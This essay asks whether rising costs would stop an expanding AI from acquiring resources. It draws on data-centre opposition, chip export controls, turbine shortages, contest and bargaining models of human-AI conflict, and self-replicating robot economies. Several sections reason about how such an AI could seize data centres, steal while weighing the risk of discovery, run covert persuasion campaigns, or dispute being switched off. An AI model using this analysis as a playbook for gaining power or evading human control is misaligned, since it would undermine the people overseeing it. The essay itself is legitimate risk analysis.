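American towns and counties have put up plenty of lawful resistance to AI companies. In its *Q1 2026* report, Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counts at least 75 data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between January and March. Those projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the total for all of 2025. Data Center Watch's second-quarter count was lower, at 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

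Two estimates for the third quarter differ widely. The climate company Relae found that opposition stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) breaks the 16 down into seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals by developers. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts cancellations in the same three months at about $130 billion. Heatmap suspects this is too low, because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Both figures exclude projects that opponents only delayed, so they aren't directly comparable with those for the first half of the year.

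Many places have also blocked data centres in advance. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned them or adopted a moratorium, which is a temporary ban (ABC 10 News, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). In July, New York became the first state to adopt a moratorium, which lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). It covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026).

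Voters seem to approve of restricting data centres. According to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, they had decided 47 local ballot measures on the subject in 2026 by the day after the November elections, and 46 of the results favoured tighter control. A week after the elections, Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" although nobody had applied to build one there. The mayor said that they "don't belong anywhere in Idaho", and it is hard to say what payment would overcome that objection. The decision is closer in other places. The Memphis council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium and then passed a 135-day one by 7–5.

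All this has so far stopped very little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked each project in areas with moratoria. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the moratoria are likely to delay 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, while 38 gigawatts should come online in 2027. Most moratoria don't affect the projects because they exclude the site, the permit or the relevant dates. However, the audit leaves out a pause in Texas, and developers face more risk in later years. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect 62 gigawatts of American additions in 2028, most of which builders have not started. They consider a long freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk.

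A small calculation suggests why hundreds of refusals can have so little effect. Suppose a developer spends $10 million preparing each proposal, and towns turn down a fraction r of them. Each approval then costs the developer 10/(1 − r) million dollars on average. If towns refuse half, which is about the share of contested projects that Heatmap found had ended in cancellation, an approval costs $20 million. If they refuse nine in ten, it costs $100 million, which is still minor for a project worth billions. At r = 1 no amount of money is enough. The cost of local opposition therefore stays low while there is another town to ask, then becomes infinite. Statewide bans matter more than town bans because they remove many alternatives at once. (The calculation ignores the time lost on each refusal, which can cost a hurried developer more than the paperwork.)

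Restrictions can benefit some of the companies they restrict by driving out rivals, which lowers the marginal cost of acquiring resources for those that remain. When the governor of Texas paused power approvals in August to audit the applicants, data-centre operators in the state welcomed the pause, according to Data Center Richness' *5 Notable Data Center Links, Aug 8 2026* (2026). Applicants had asked the Texas grid for 475 gigawatts, more than five times its peak demand, and the operators blamed speculators.

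### Chips that sellers may not sell

A buyer turned away by one town can try another, but it has fewer alternatives if the American government refuses it advanced AI chips, because American companies design most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just within the original limits.

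Some restricted chips still reach China, but buyers there pay more for them. In June 2023 Reuters found Nvidia's A100 chip on sale in Shenzhen for about $20,000, twice the usual price. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months, and that a rack of eight B200 chips sold there for about $490,000, around 50 percent more than in the United States.

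The 50 percent premium is for small quantities of smuggled chips, so it does not show that the controls raise the cost of computing power in China by half. If the whole $1 billion had gone on B200s at that price, it would have bought about 16,000 of them, with roughly a third of the computing power in one of the eight buildings at Abilene. A buyer who wanted a million chips could not get them this way at a 50 percent premium, and probably not at a 500 percent one, because so large a flow would be hard to hide. The premium also depends on demand, so it can fall because smuggling has become easier or because buyers have found something else to use.

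A state can replace a ban on sales with something close to a tax, and can later restore the ban. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which had been banned from sale to China, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The buyer's government may also obstruct a sale that the seller's government allows. Earlier that year Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

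### The Hunt brothers' silver

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, two Texas oil heirs, borrowed heavily in the 1970s to buy enormous amounts of silver. They bought both metal and futures contracts, which are agreements to take delivery later at a price fixed now. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to about $50 in January 1980. A steep supply curve and buying by other speculators explain some of this rise. The high price also increased supply, because people sold their silver spoons and candlesticks to be melted.

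On January 7, 1980, the Commodity Exchange in New York limited the number of silver contracts that any one trader could hold. On January 21 it allowed only trades that closed existing positions, so nobody could place a new bet on a rising price. By March 27 the price had fallen below $11, and the Hunts could not meet their brokers' demands for cash. They needed a loan of more than $1 billion to pay their debts.

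The new rules were only part of the reason the price fell, since high interest rates and the melting down of household silver would have lowered it anyway. But the Hunts could not have predicted the rules from an estimate of silver's supply elasticity. The exchange acted because their position had become so large, which makes this a clear example of a positive dy/dk. The response also caused them losses on what they already owned, whereas a steep supply curve only makes further purchases more expensive. The Hunts complained that members of the exchange's board stood to gain from a lower price. If they were right, the people who set the rules were also on the other side of the trade, which is another difference from a supply curve.

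### The price of taking by force

An agent that cannot buy what it wants might try to take it. Economists usually model fights with a contest function, which gives each side's chance of winning from the effort that both put in. In the best-known version, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying, a side that spends x against an opponent that spends y wins with probability

x/(x + y).

If the prize is worth R, that side's expected gain is Rx/(x + y) − x. It should keep spending until another dollar of effort adds only a dollar of expected prize, which happens when

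Ry/(x + y)² = 1.

Two equal sides choose the same effort, so x = y, and the condition becomes R/(4x) = 1. Each side spends R/4. If the prize is $100, each spends $25 and has an even chance of winning, so each gains $25 on average. The fight uses up half the value of the prize. If they had split it without fighting, each would have had $50.

The cost of a better chance of winning rises quickly. Against an opponent who spends $25, a side must spend $75 for a 75 percent chance and $225 for a 90 percent chance, and no amount guarantees a win.

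In 1989 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this ratio form with one in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

1/(1 + e^(−m(x − y))),

where m measures how much a lead counts. The two give very different pictures of a slightly unequal fight. Suppose the opponent spends 100 and m is 0.1:

| Own effort | Chance of winning, ratio form | Chance of winning, difference form |
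|---|---|---|
| 80 | 44% | 12% |
| 90 | 47% | 27% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 52% | 73% |
| 120 | 55% | 88% |
| 150 | 60% | 99% |

In the difference form, a lead of 10 percent nearly triples the odds of winning. Effort brings increasing returns until the sides are level and decreasing returns afterwards, a pattern Hirshleifer considered closer to military experience. An agent that is catching up with its opponents therefore needs less effort to gain each further point of probability, and may have a strong incentive to speed up when the others would like it to stop.

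Peace is also possible under the difference form, because an unarmed side keeps some chance of holding what it has. Under the ratio form, both sides always arm, because if one spends nothing, the other can win the entire prize with a single dollar. With m at 0.1 in the difference form, the first dollar of effort raises the chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points, so neither side has a reason to arm over a prize worth less than $40. Hirshleifer suggested that the ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides can see everything, and the difference form fights in which the loser can retreat to a refuge and the winner gets tired.

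### Distance and coalitions

Neither function accounts for where the fight takes place. Kenneth Boulding argued in *Conflict and Defense* (1962) that a state's strength declines with distance from home, because it has to move and supply its forces. Suppose two states have capitals 1,000 kilometres apart, and each has a strength of 100 at its capital and loses 5 for every 100 kilometres away from it. They are equally strong at the halfway point. If one grows to 140, the point of equal strength moves to 900 kilometres from its capital, and at 150 it matches its rival even at the rival's capital. The farther territory is from home, the more strength a state needs to win it.

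Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts that the loss of strength over distance has any obvious counterpart in a conflict between humans and AI systems. AI may have no territory of its own, and the data centres it runs on may be inside human cities. Software also loses no strength by travelling. Distance would still limit an AI that needed to guard power stations or repair machines, since those jobs have to be done in a particular place.

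Resistance also grows when the resisters combine. Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states usually ally against whichever state threatens them most. They judge the threat by how powerful a state is, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions look. Because power is only one of these factors, an agent that seems peaceful can grow larger before others unite against it. Walt also found that weak states next to a strong threat sometimes ally with it instead.

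Consider a power with a strength of 4 and five states with a strength of 1 each. If it attacks them one at a time and adds each defeated state's strength to its own, its chances under the two contest functions are as follows, with m now set to 1 because the numbers are smaller:

| Fight | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 5 against 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 6 against 1 | 86% | 99% |
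| 7 against 1 | 88% | over 99% |
| 8 against 1 | 89% | over 99% |
| Winning all five in turn | 44% | 93% |
| One fight against all five together | 44% | 27% |

Under the ratio form, the attacker's chance of beating all five states in turn is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 8/9 = 4/9, the same as its chance of beating the coalition in one battle. Uniting therefore makes the states no safer as a group. Under the difference form, uniting cuts the attacker's chance of beating all five from 93 percent to 27 percent.

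The states' chances depend heavily on when they unite. Under the difference form, all five together have a 73 percent chance of stopping the power. If they wait until it has absorbed one of them, the remaining four face a strength of 5 and have a 27 percent chance. If they wait until it has absorbed two, the last three have a 5 percent chance. But the threat is easiest to dismiss at the start, and each state would rather let the others do the fighting, so they may not unite until two have fallen.

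### Whether conquest pays

A conqueror's chance of success depends a good deal on how much it can get out of the states it takes. The example assumes that each conquered state adds its full strength to the conqueror's. If the power instead gains nothing and has to leave half a unit of strength behind to guard each state it holds, its chance of beating all five in turn falls from 93 percent to 46 percent.

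Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest had become pointless, because a modern country's wealth depends on credit and trade, which an invader would destroy by seizing them. Stephen Brooks updated the argument in 1999. Companies now spread production over many countries, so a conqueror who captured a factory might hold only one step of a process whose other steps are abroad. Advanced economies also rely on skilled people who do their best work when they are free to think and travel.

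Peter Liberman tested the pessimistic view in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), using cases in which one state had occupied another's industrial economy. The cases include Germany's occupation of western Europe in the Second World War, Japan's rule over Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Liberman found that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal. Using few of its own officials, Germany took a large share of the output of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, much of it through payments it forced on their governments.

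Liberman's explanation is the opposite of Angell's. An advanced economy produces far more than its people need to survive, so an occupier can take more. Railways, telephones and police files help the occupier keep control. Workers depend on their wages, and a worker who resists alone risks a great deal and changes little. Gentler occupiers did worse at first. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect reparations, German workers refused for months to cooperate.

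Liberman's evidence persuades me that an occupied economy can yield more than the occupation costs, but it does not settle whether conquest benefits the conqueror overall. Germany gained from occupying France, but its conquests also helped unite the coalition that destroyed it. The gains can also fade over time. The Soviet Union profited from eastern Europe in the early years, but later supplied its satellites with cheap oil while their industries fell behind.

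How much an AI system would gain from a seizure would depend on what it seized. A data centre is useful immediately, as long as power and spare parts keep coming. A chip factory depends on materials, machine parts and engineers from several countries, so a seizure might halt production within weeks. Brooks's point about skilled people would weaken if copies of the AI could do their intellectual work, though someone would still have to do physical maintenance, such as replacing broken fans.

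### Bargains and why they fail

Fighting destroys part of the prize, so there is usually a way to divide it that both sides would prefer to a fight. In 1995, James Fearon made this the starting point of the bargaining model of war and asked why wars still happen. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies the model to humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities.

Let the disputed resources be worth 1 in total. If A and B fight, A wins with probability p, and the war destroys a fraction d of the resources. War is then worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A will accept any share of at least p(1 − d), and B will accept any share for A up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war, and A's largest share is 1 minus that amount.) If p is 0.5 and a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources,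 both sides do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than they would by fighting.

The distance between those limits is always d. The more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for a deal.

No bargain is possible if the sides disagree enough about who would win. Suppose d is 0.2, A puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, and B puts A's chance at 40 percent. A then insists on at least 0.56, while B will concede at most 0.52. At this value of d, bargaining fails whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by more than 25 percentage points.

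Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree in this way. Tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of victory, and there has been no earlier war between the two to serve as a guide. Both sides may bluff. Some people may also assume that an AI can never be more than a tool, and put its chance of winning at zero. These are good reasons to expect uncertainty, but two sides that are equally unsure can still reach a deal if they put the odds at about the same level. Goldstein's case also requires the two sides to err in opposite directions, and there is less evidence for that.

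A shift in power can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose humans and an AI divide resources worth 1 this year and again next year, and the winner of a war this year keeps what is left in both years. The AI has a 10 percent chance of winning now and will have a 90 percent chance next year. War would destroy 20 percent of the resources. If humans attack now, they expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI will insist on at least the 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 it would expect from war, which leaves them at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to humans, less than the 1.44 they expect from war, so they attack even though the AI would give up everything this year to prevent it.

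The AI could avoid this war if it could bind itself to ask for less next year, but it has no way to make that promise believable. Goldstein points out that some disputes between humans and AI would be about power, such as whether humans may switch an AI off or whether the AI may improve itself. Compromise on these questions is unusually hard because any concession changes each side's chances of winning the next dispute. Others may therefore resist an expanding agent's acquisitions because of what it could do with the resources later, even if they don't mind losing them.

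Goldstein also asks whether a war, once begun, would stay limited. In an illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets nothing, while the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by relying on obvious lines, such as a river, a border or the line between nuclear and other weapons. If an AI has no cities or civilians of its own, few lines may mean the same thing to both sides.

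Goldstein proposes remedies that follow from these causes, including measuring AI abilities better, capping their growth, and trading with AI systems that can own property, so that both sides would lose more from war. This analysis assumes that the AI systems' goals conflict with ours and that their power is comparable to ours. Goldstein sets aside systems that are dramatically stronger than humans, because the losses from a conflict shrink as the gap in power becomes extreme. If p is 0.99 and d is 0.01, the stronger side expects 98 percent of everything from war, so it will reject any bargain that leaves the weaker side more than 2 percent.

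### Past the peak

Resistance can therefore produce a cost curve that rises and then collapses. Take the power with a strength of 4 again, now facing ten states with a strength of 1 each. Suppose they unite only after it has absorbed two of them, and from then on all the remaining states defend whichever one it attacks. Under the difference form with m at 1, a 90 percent chance of winning takes a lead of 2.2. The table shows how much extra strength the power has to raise for each fight:

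| State attacked | Power's own strength | Opposing strength | Extra strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3rd | 6 | 8 | 4.2 |
| 4th | 7 | 7 | 2.2 |
| 5th | 8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 6th to 10th | 9 and rising | 5 and falling | 0 |

The third state is as weak as the others, but to take it the expanding power must raise 70 percent more strength than it has. Otherwise it stops at two states. Once it has taken the third, the fourth requires half as much, and from the sixth onward resistance adds nothing to the strength required.

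How quickly the extra amount needed for each conquest falls depends on whether conquered states add to the power's strength. If they add nothing, the power needs an extra 6.2 units for the third state and one unit less for each successive state, so it still needs an extra 0.2 units for the ninth.

Resistance can also start strong and then weaken without violence. A developer would face a hard political fight to persuade a national government to override local bans, but very little local resistance once it succeeded.

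## What keeps acquisition costs flat or lowers them

Sellers, rivals and governments can make the next bundle of resources more expensive only if the agent needs something from them. An operation that makes its own inputs does not face higher costs just because it needs more of them. Its costs depend on how many machines and how much material its technology requires to build another machine. If those requirements never change, the operation can grow a millionfold and still get each new bundle at the original cost.

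### An economy that makes its own inputs

In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a model of an economy in which every input is also a product. Each process turns one list of goods into another over a year, with constant returns to scale. Write A for the table of inputs that the processes use, B for the table of their outputs, and x for the scale at which each process runs. The fastest steady growth is the largest α for which some x satisfies

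Bx ≥ αAx,

so that this year's output covers α times this year's inputs for every good.

Suppose there are only two goods, robots and steel, and that a year's work wears out the robots and uses up the steel. Over the year, 2 robots and 80 tonnes of steel make 20 new robots, while 8 robots and 20 tonnes of steel make 200 tonnes of steel. An operation that starts with 10 robots and 100 tonnes therefore ends the year with 20 robots and 200 tonnes. It can then repeat this at twice the size, so α is 2.

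In this economy a robot is worth ten tonnes of steel. Making one takes a tenth of a robot, worth one tonne, and four tonnes of steel, so inputs worth five tonnes become a product worth ten within a year. Steel also returns twice the value of its inputs. Von Neumann proved that, in general, the rate of return equals the growth rate. An expanding agent's marginal acquisition cost is flat, because the ten-millionth robot takes the same five tonnes' worth of inputs as the tenth.

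### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, applies this idea to AI in three stages. At first, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the factories and robots together make a full copy of themselves about once a year, using roughly today's physical technology. Much later, machines built at the scale of molecules might copy themselves in days or weeks. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doubling and the limits set by natural resources. Ten doublings increase the size of an operation about a thousandfold, which takes ten years if it doubles every year and ten weeks if it doubles every week.

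Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the yearly figure some support, concluding from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. For example, if a group of factories has machines and buildings worth one year of its output and puts all of that output into more machines and buildings, it doubles in a year. If half of the output goes to other purposes, doubling takes about 20 months. An agent that spends resources on its actual goal therefore grows more slowly than one that only expands.

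These estimates assume that robots can do every job in the chain, including those in mines and chip factories, but nobody has yet built a factory complex that copies itself. Construction times are also longer than the estimates suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and that doesn't include making its chips. Robots might build faster, but the yearly figure is still a calculation about a possible economy.

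### Land, ore and permission

In von Neumann's model, the economy can make everything it needs. Suppose instead that each group of ten robots also needs a site, and that there are only 1,000 suitable sites. An operation that starts on one site and doubles every year fills them all in about ten years. Finding another 1,000 sites would allow one more year of doubling.

Resources usually get worse before they run out, and David Ricardo explained in 1817 how this raises prices. Farmers use the best land first, and when demand grows they move on to poorer land, where the same amount of grain takes more work. The price of grain must cover the cost on the poorest land in use, so the owners of better land can collect the difference as rent.

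Suppose a tonne of ore takes one day of robot work at the best mine, two days at the next and four at the worst. Once the operation needs all three mines, a tonne of ore sells for the equivalent of four days' work, and the owner of the best mine collects three days' worth as rent. An agent that owned all three mines would not pay this rent, but its next tonne would still take four days of work.

Worsening resources can stop the robot-and-steel economy from growing. If poorer ore doubles the number of robots needed for each tonne of steel, the growth rate falls from 100 percent a year to 50 percent. If it quadruples the number, growth falls to 11 percent, and at about five times the original number, growth stops. Ricardo feared that rising food prices would similarly reduce profits in Britain until investment stopped. Better farming and imported grain prevented this, and better mining robots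 might do the same for an automated economy. But better robots can't supply a town's permission to build or a second plot next to the same power line.

### Data centres that build their own power plants

AI companies have begun making one of their own inputs, electricity. New grid connections take years, so data-centre operators are building power plants on site. Most of these plants burn gas and need turbines, which only a few companies make. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* notes that the new plants add to the competition for turbines.

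The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that worldwide gas turbine orders stood at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while factory capacity was 60 to 70 gigawatts. Its *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* forecasts a price of $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. It cites SB Energy's planned 9.2-gigawatt gas plant at Portsmouth, which could need 24 to 30 large turbines. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, made only about 50 a year before it began to expand.

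GE Vernova charges about 50 percent more per kilowatt on 2026 orders than on 2025 orders, according to Ehsan (2026), in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*. In the third quarter of 2026 it shipped 5 gigawatts of turbines and signed contracts for 11, bringing the total under contract to 122 gigawatts, which would take about six years to ship at that rate. In July, GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, and by October it had sold production slots for 2032. About a fifth of its gas customers are buying for data centres. Most of the rest are traditional customers such as utilities, some of which also need the power for data centres.

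When a scarce part becomes more expensive, the cost of the finished plant rises by a smaller percentage. Turbines make up 20 to 30 percent of the cost of an efficient gas plant, so a 50 percent rise in their price adds 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the plant. Other parts have also become more expensive. BloombergNEF, a research firm, found that the cost of building an American gas plant rose 66 percent between 2023 and 2025, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Cost of building US gas plants spikes 66%, report says*. Turbines alone could account for this increase only if their price had more than tripled in those two years.

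Waiting times do not shrink in the same way. A power plant cannot produce electricity without its turbine, so a five-year wait for the turbine delays the whole plant and any data centre that depends on it.

High prices have drawn in more supply. GE Vernova is raising its output to 70 to 80 large turbines a year, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity. *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market as Equipment Crunch Widens Supplier* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo has returned to the American market. But *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow, 2026) estimates that all manufacturers' plans together could add only about 30 percent to yearly capacity by 2030. A 30 percent increase on Wood Mackenzie's figure would bring capacity to 78 to 91 gigawatts a year, still less than the orders of 2025.

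Wood Mackenzie blames the limits on turbine production on a shortage of specialised workers and, above all, of turbine blades grown from a single crystal of metal, which only a handful of suppliers can make in quantity. Money does not seem to be the obstacle, since GE Vernova's expansion costs a little over $160 million, about one percent of the cash it expects to generate this year. Manufacturers may also be wary of expanding because orders fell so sharply after the last boom. American orders reached 66 gigawatts in 2000 and then stayed between zero and 11 gigawatts a year until 2023, according to S&P Global.

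A data centre that leaves the grid no longer has to wait for a connection, but it has to wait for a turbine, and the turbine maker has to wait for blades. It also has to buy gas, whose price may rise as other data centres do the same. Generating its own power can still be worthwhile, because a turbine may arrive sooner than a grid connection. To get the flat costs of von Neumann's model, though, the company would have to make the turbines, the blades and the machines that make the blades.

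### Buying in bulk and paying early

Large buyers often pay less per unit than small ones. Suppose a custom chip costs $500 million to design and $3,000 to make. A buyer that orders 100,000 pays $8,000 each, and one that orders a million pays $3,500. The saving comes from spreading the design cost over more chips, so it shrinks as orders grow. Going from one million chips to ten million saves only another $450 per chip.

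Experience can lower the production cost itself. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If a chip maker's cost per chip falls by 20 percent with each doubling, it falls by nearly 90 percent by the time the total number made has grown a thousandfold. But these savings lower the buyer's price only if sellers compete for its orders. While memory chips are scarce, makers such as SK hynix can keep the savings as profit.

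A large buyer can also persuade suppliers to build. Suppose a new factory costs $10 billion. Over its life it will earn $15 billion if demand lasts and $3 billion if demand collapses, and the supplier thinks demand has a 40 percent chance of lasting. The supplier expects to earn $7.8 billion, so it doesn't build. If a buyer promises to pay $7.5 billion for half of the factory's output whether or not demand lasts, the supplier can expect $11.4 billion, with $7.5 billion from the buyer and $3.9 billion from the other half, so it builds.

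The promise moves the risk to the buyer. If demand collapses, the buyer has paid $7.5 billion for output worth $1.5 billion. This risk matters less to an agent with firm long-term plans that knows it will use the output itself, so it can make suppliers a promise that a more hesitant rival can't. Long contracts may therefore do more than any discount to keep its costs flat, if suppliers can expand.

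Turbine buyers in 2026 get much less for their commitments. GE Vernova takes deposits to hold places on its production line years ahead, and its prices have kept rising. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens took 15 gigawatts of orders in a single quarter, with waits of three years or more. An early deposit gives the maker some assurance that a larger factory will pay off, but it cannot increase the supply of single-crystal blades within months. A big commitment also reveals to the seller how much the buyer wants and for how long, the kind of information Disney took care to hide from landowners in Florida.

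### Getting more from each bundle

An agent can also expand by getting more work out of the bundles it has. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could answer 75 percent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

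The decline is fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for an ability that nobody else offers. If so, part of the decline comes from thinner profit margins, and an agent that runs its own models on its own chips would not benefit from that part. Chips account for little of the total. Epoch AI finds that computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year. The remaining eight- or ninefold yearly improvement must come from other sources, including smaller models, better software and thinner margins.

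An agent that needs a thirteenth as much computing for each job might buy more bundles rather than fewer. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines made it profitable to use steam for more purposes, and Britain burned more coal than before.

Which of the two happens depends on how quickly further work loses its value. Suppose that one percent more work lowers the value of the next unit of work by δ percent, and that each bundle now does g times as much work. The next bundle is then worth g^(1−δ) times as much as before at the same number of bundles. With a supply elasticity of ε, the agent's best number of bundles changes by a factor of

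g^((1−δ)/(1/ε + δ)).

For a 13-fold improvement, this gives:

| Fall in value (δ) | Bundles, constant price | Bundles, ε = 0.5 | Total work, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 times | 1.7 times | 22 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged | 13 times |
| 2 | 0.28 times | 0.53 times | 6.9 times |

The agent buys more bundles if value falls slowly (δ below 1), because each does more, and fewer if value falls quickly. The last column matters most for an agent facing a steep supply curve. With δ at 0.5, that agent buys only 70 percent more bundles but does 22 times as much work, so counting its chips would miss most of its growth.

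AI companies have so far behaved like an agent with δ below 1. The cost of training the most advanced models rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, even though each dollar buys more computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing grew from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a set of test questions on new models has stayed flat or risen, since developers use the savings for larger models that reason for longer. This doesn't prove that cheaper work caused the extra spending, because models also became able to do new kinds of jobs and investors supplied a great deal of money.

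The 13-fold figure applies to a fixed level of ability, but an agent that has to outwit rivals must match their current systems, which benefit from the same improvements. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test questions are only a rough guide to real work. Cheaper reasoning also does little to reduce the amount of steel a robot needs or the land a factory occupies.

### Switching between channels

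An agent can usually get what it needs in more than one way, whether by buying a bundle, making one, persuading someone to hand one over, or seizing one. To keep its total cost down, it should get each bundle through the cheapest channel. It therefore uses every open channel up to the point where the next bundle costs the same in all of them.

Suppose the marginal cost of buying starts at $40 and rises by $2 with each bundle, while making a bundle always costs $100. The agent buys its first 30 bundles, at which point the next purchase would cost $100, and makes the rest. If it wants 100 bundles, it makes 70 and spends $9,100 in total. Buying all 100 would have cost $14,000, with the last one costing $240. The rising cost of buying no longer limits the agent's growth, because it can make each additional bundle for $100.

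Now suppose a government taxes each purchase at $30. The agent halves its purchases to 15 and makes 85 bundles itself. Its total cost rises by about 7 percent, to $9,775, but its marginal cost is still $100. If the agent stops expanding when the next bundle costs more than it is worth, it stops at the same size as before.

Channels combine in the opposite way from inputs. A bundle needs all of its inputs, so the one with the steepest supply curve comes to dominate its cost. A buyer needs only one channel for each bundle, so the flattest channel dominates. If the agent gets 80 percent of its bundles from a channel with a supply elasticity of 0.5 and 20 percent from one with an elasticity of 10, the combined elasticity is the average weighted by quantity,

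0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.4.

The elasticity rises toward 10 as the agent grows and relies more on the flat channel. If the same figures belonged to two inputs that made up 80 and 20 percent of a bundle's cost, the elasticity would be only about 0.6 and would fall toward 0.5 as the agent grew.

Seizing resources involves no purchase price, but where discovery means losing everything, the expected cost of the next theft grows with the agent's holdings. If each theft carries a 1 percent risk of discovery and bundles of resources are worth $100 each, the agent loses an average of $1 per theft for every bundle it already has. If it can buy bundles legally for $60, it steals until it has 60 and then starts buying. If the legal price rises to $80, it steals until it has 80. Making computing power more expensive to restrain AI systems could therefore push an agent that is willing to steal toward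 more theft, unless theft also becomes riskier.

Persuasion matters most for inputs that nobody can manufacture and that money often can't buy, such as permits. An AI system can send the same argument to a million people almost as cheaply as to one. But the people who are easiest to convince agree first, so the cost of gaining each further supporter is likely to rise. A large campaign is also hard to keep secret. A single success can make other ways of acquiring resources easier. For example, if a national government overrides local bans on data centres, resistance to further building may collapse.

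Having several ways to acquire a resource helps less if they share a scarce input. A data centre can buy power from the grid or build its own gas plant, but if the grid needs new gas plants to serve it, both options require gas turbines. When turbine prices rise, both options become more expensive, so switching between them saves little. Similarly, a company can rent computing power or buy its own chips, but the rental provider has to buy chips too.

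Persuasion and seizure are also limited to moving existing resources. An agent that already holds most of the world's chips can grow further only through new factories, which need sites, ore and power.

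## Whether acquisition costs would stop an expanding AI

Steep supply curves, the risk of discovery and organised resistance all make further resources more expensive. An AI system that tried to gather resources might therefore run into these costs and stop while it was still small enough to be harmless. This hope depends on four premises:

1. Another bundle adds about as much output as the last one.
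2. The next bundle costs more to obtain than the last one.
3. That cost overtakes the bundle's value before the AI's holdings become dangerous.
4. The AI can't flatten the cost curve or change to a cheaper channel.

The first two have the most evidence behind them, but the conclusion depends mainly on the other two.

Costs can affect an AI's expansion without stopping it. A five-year wait for turbines delays an operation's growth but doesn't reduce its final size. A tax on chips may redirect the operation toward making its own chips or stealing them. Slowing an AI gives people more time to notice it and respond, while redirecting it can make matters better or worse. The argument holds only if costs stop the AI's expansion before it reaches a dangerous size.

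### How much would be dangerous

The premise that output per bundle of resources does not fall as the AI expands is fairly safe, because an AI can copy an operation that already works. If output per bundle did fall, the AI would stop expanding sooner.

Some resources are worth far more together than apart, because with enough of them an AI would no longer have to bargain with anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed this possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) summarises his idea of a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other things sufficient for complete world domination. An AI one bundle of resources short of such a lead would pay a great deal for that bundle, even if it were no more productive than the others.

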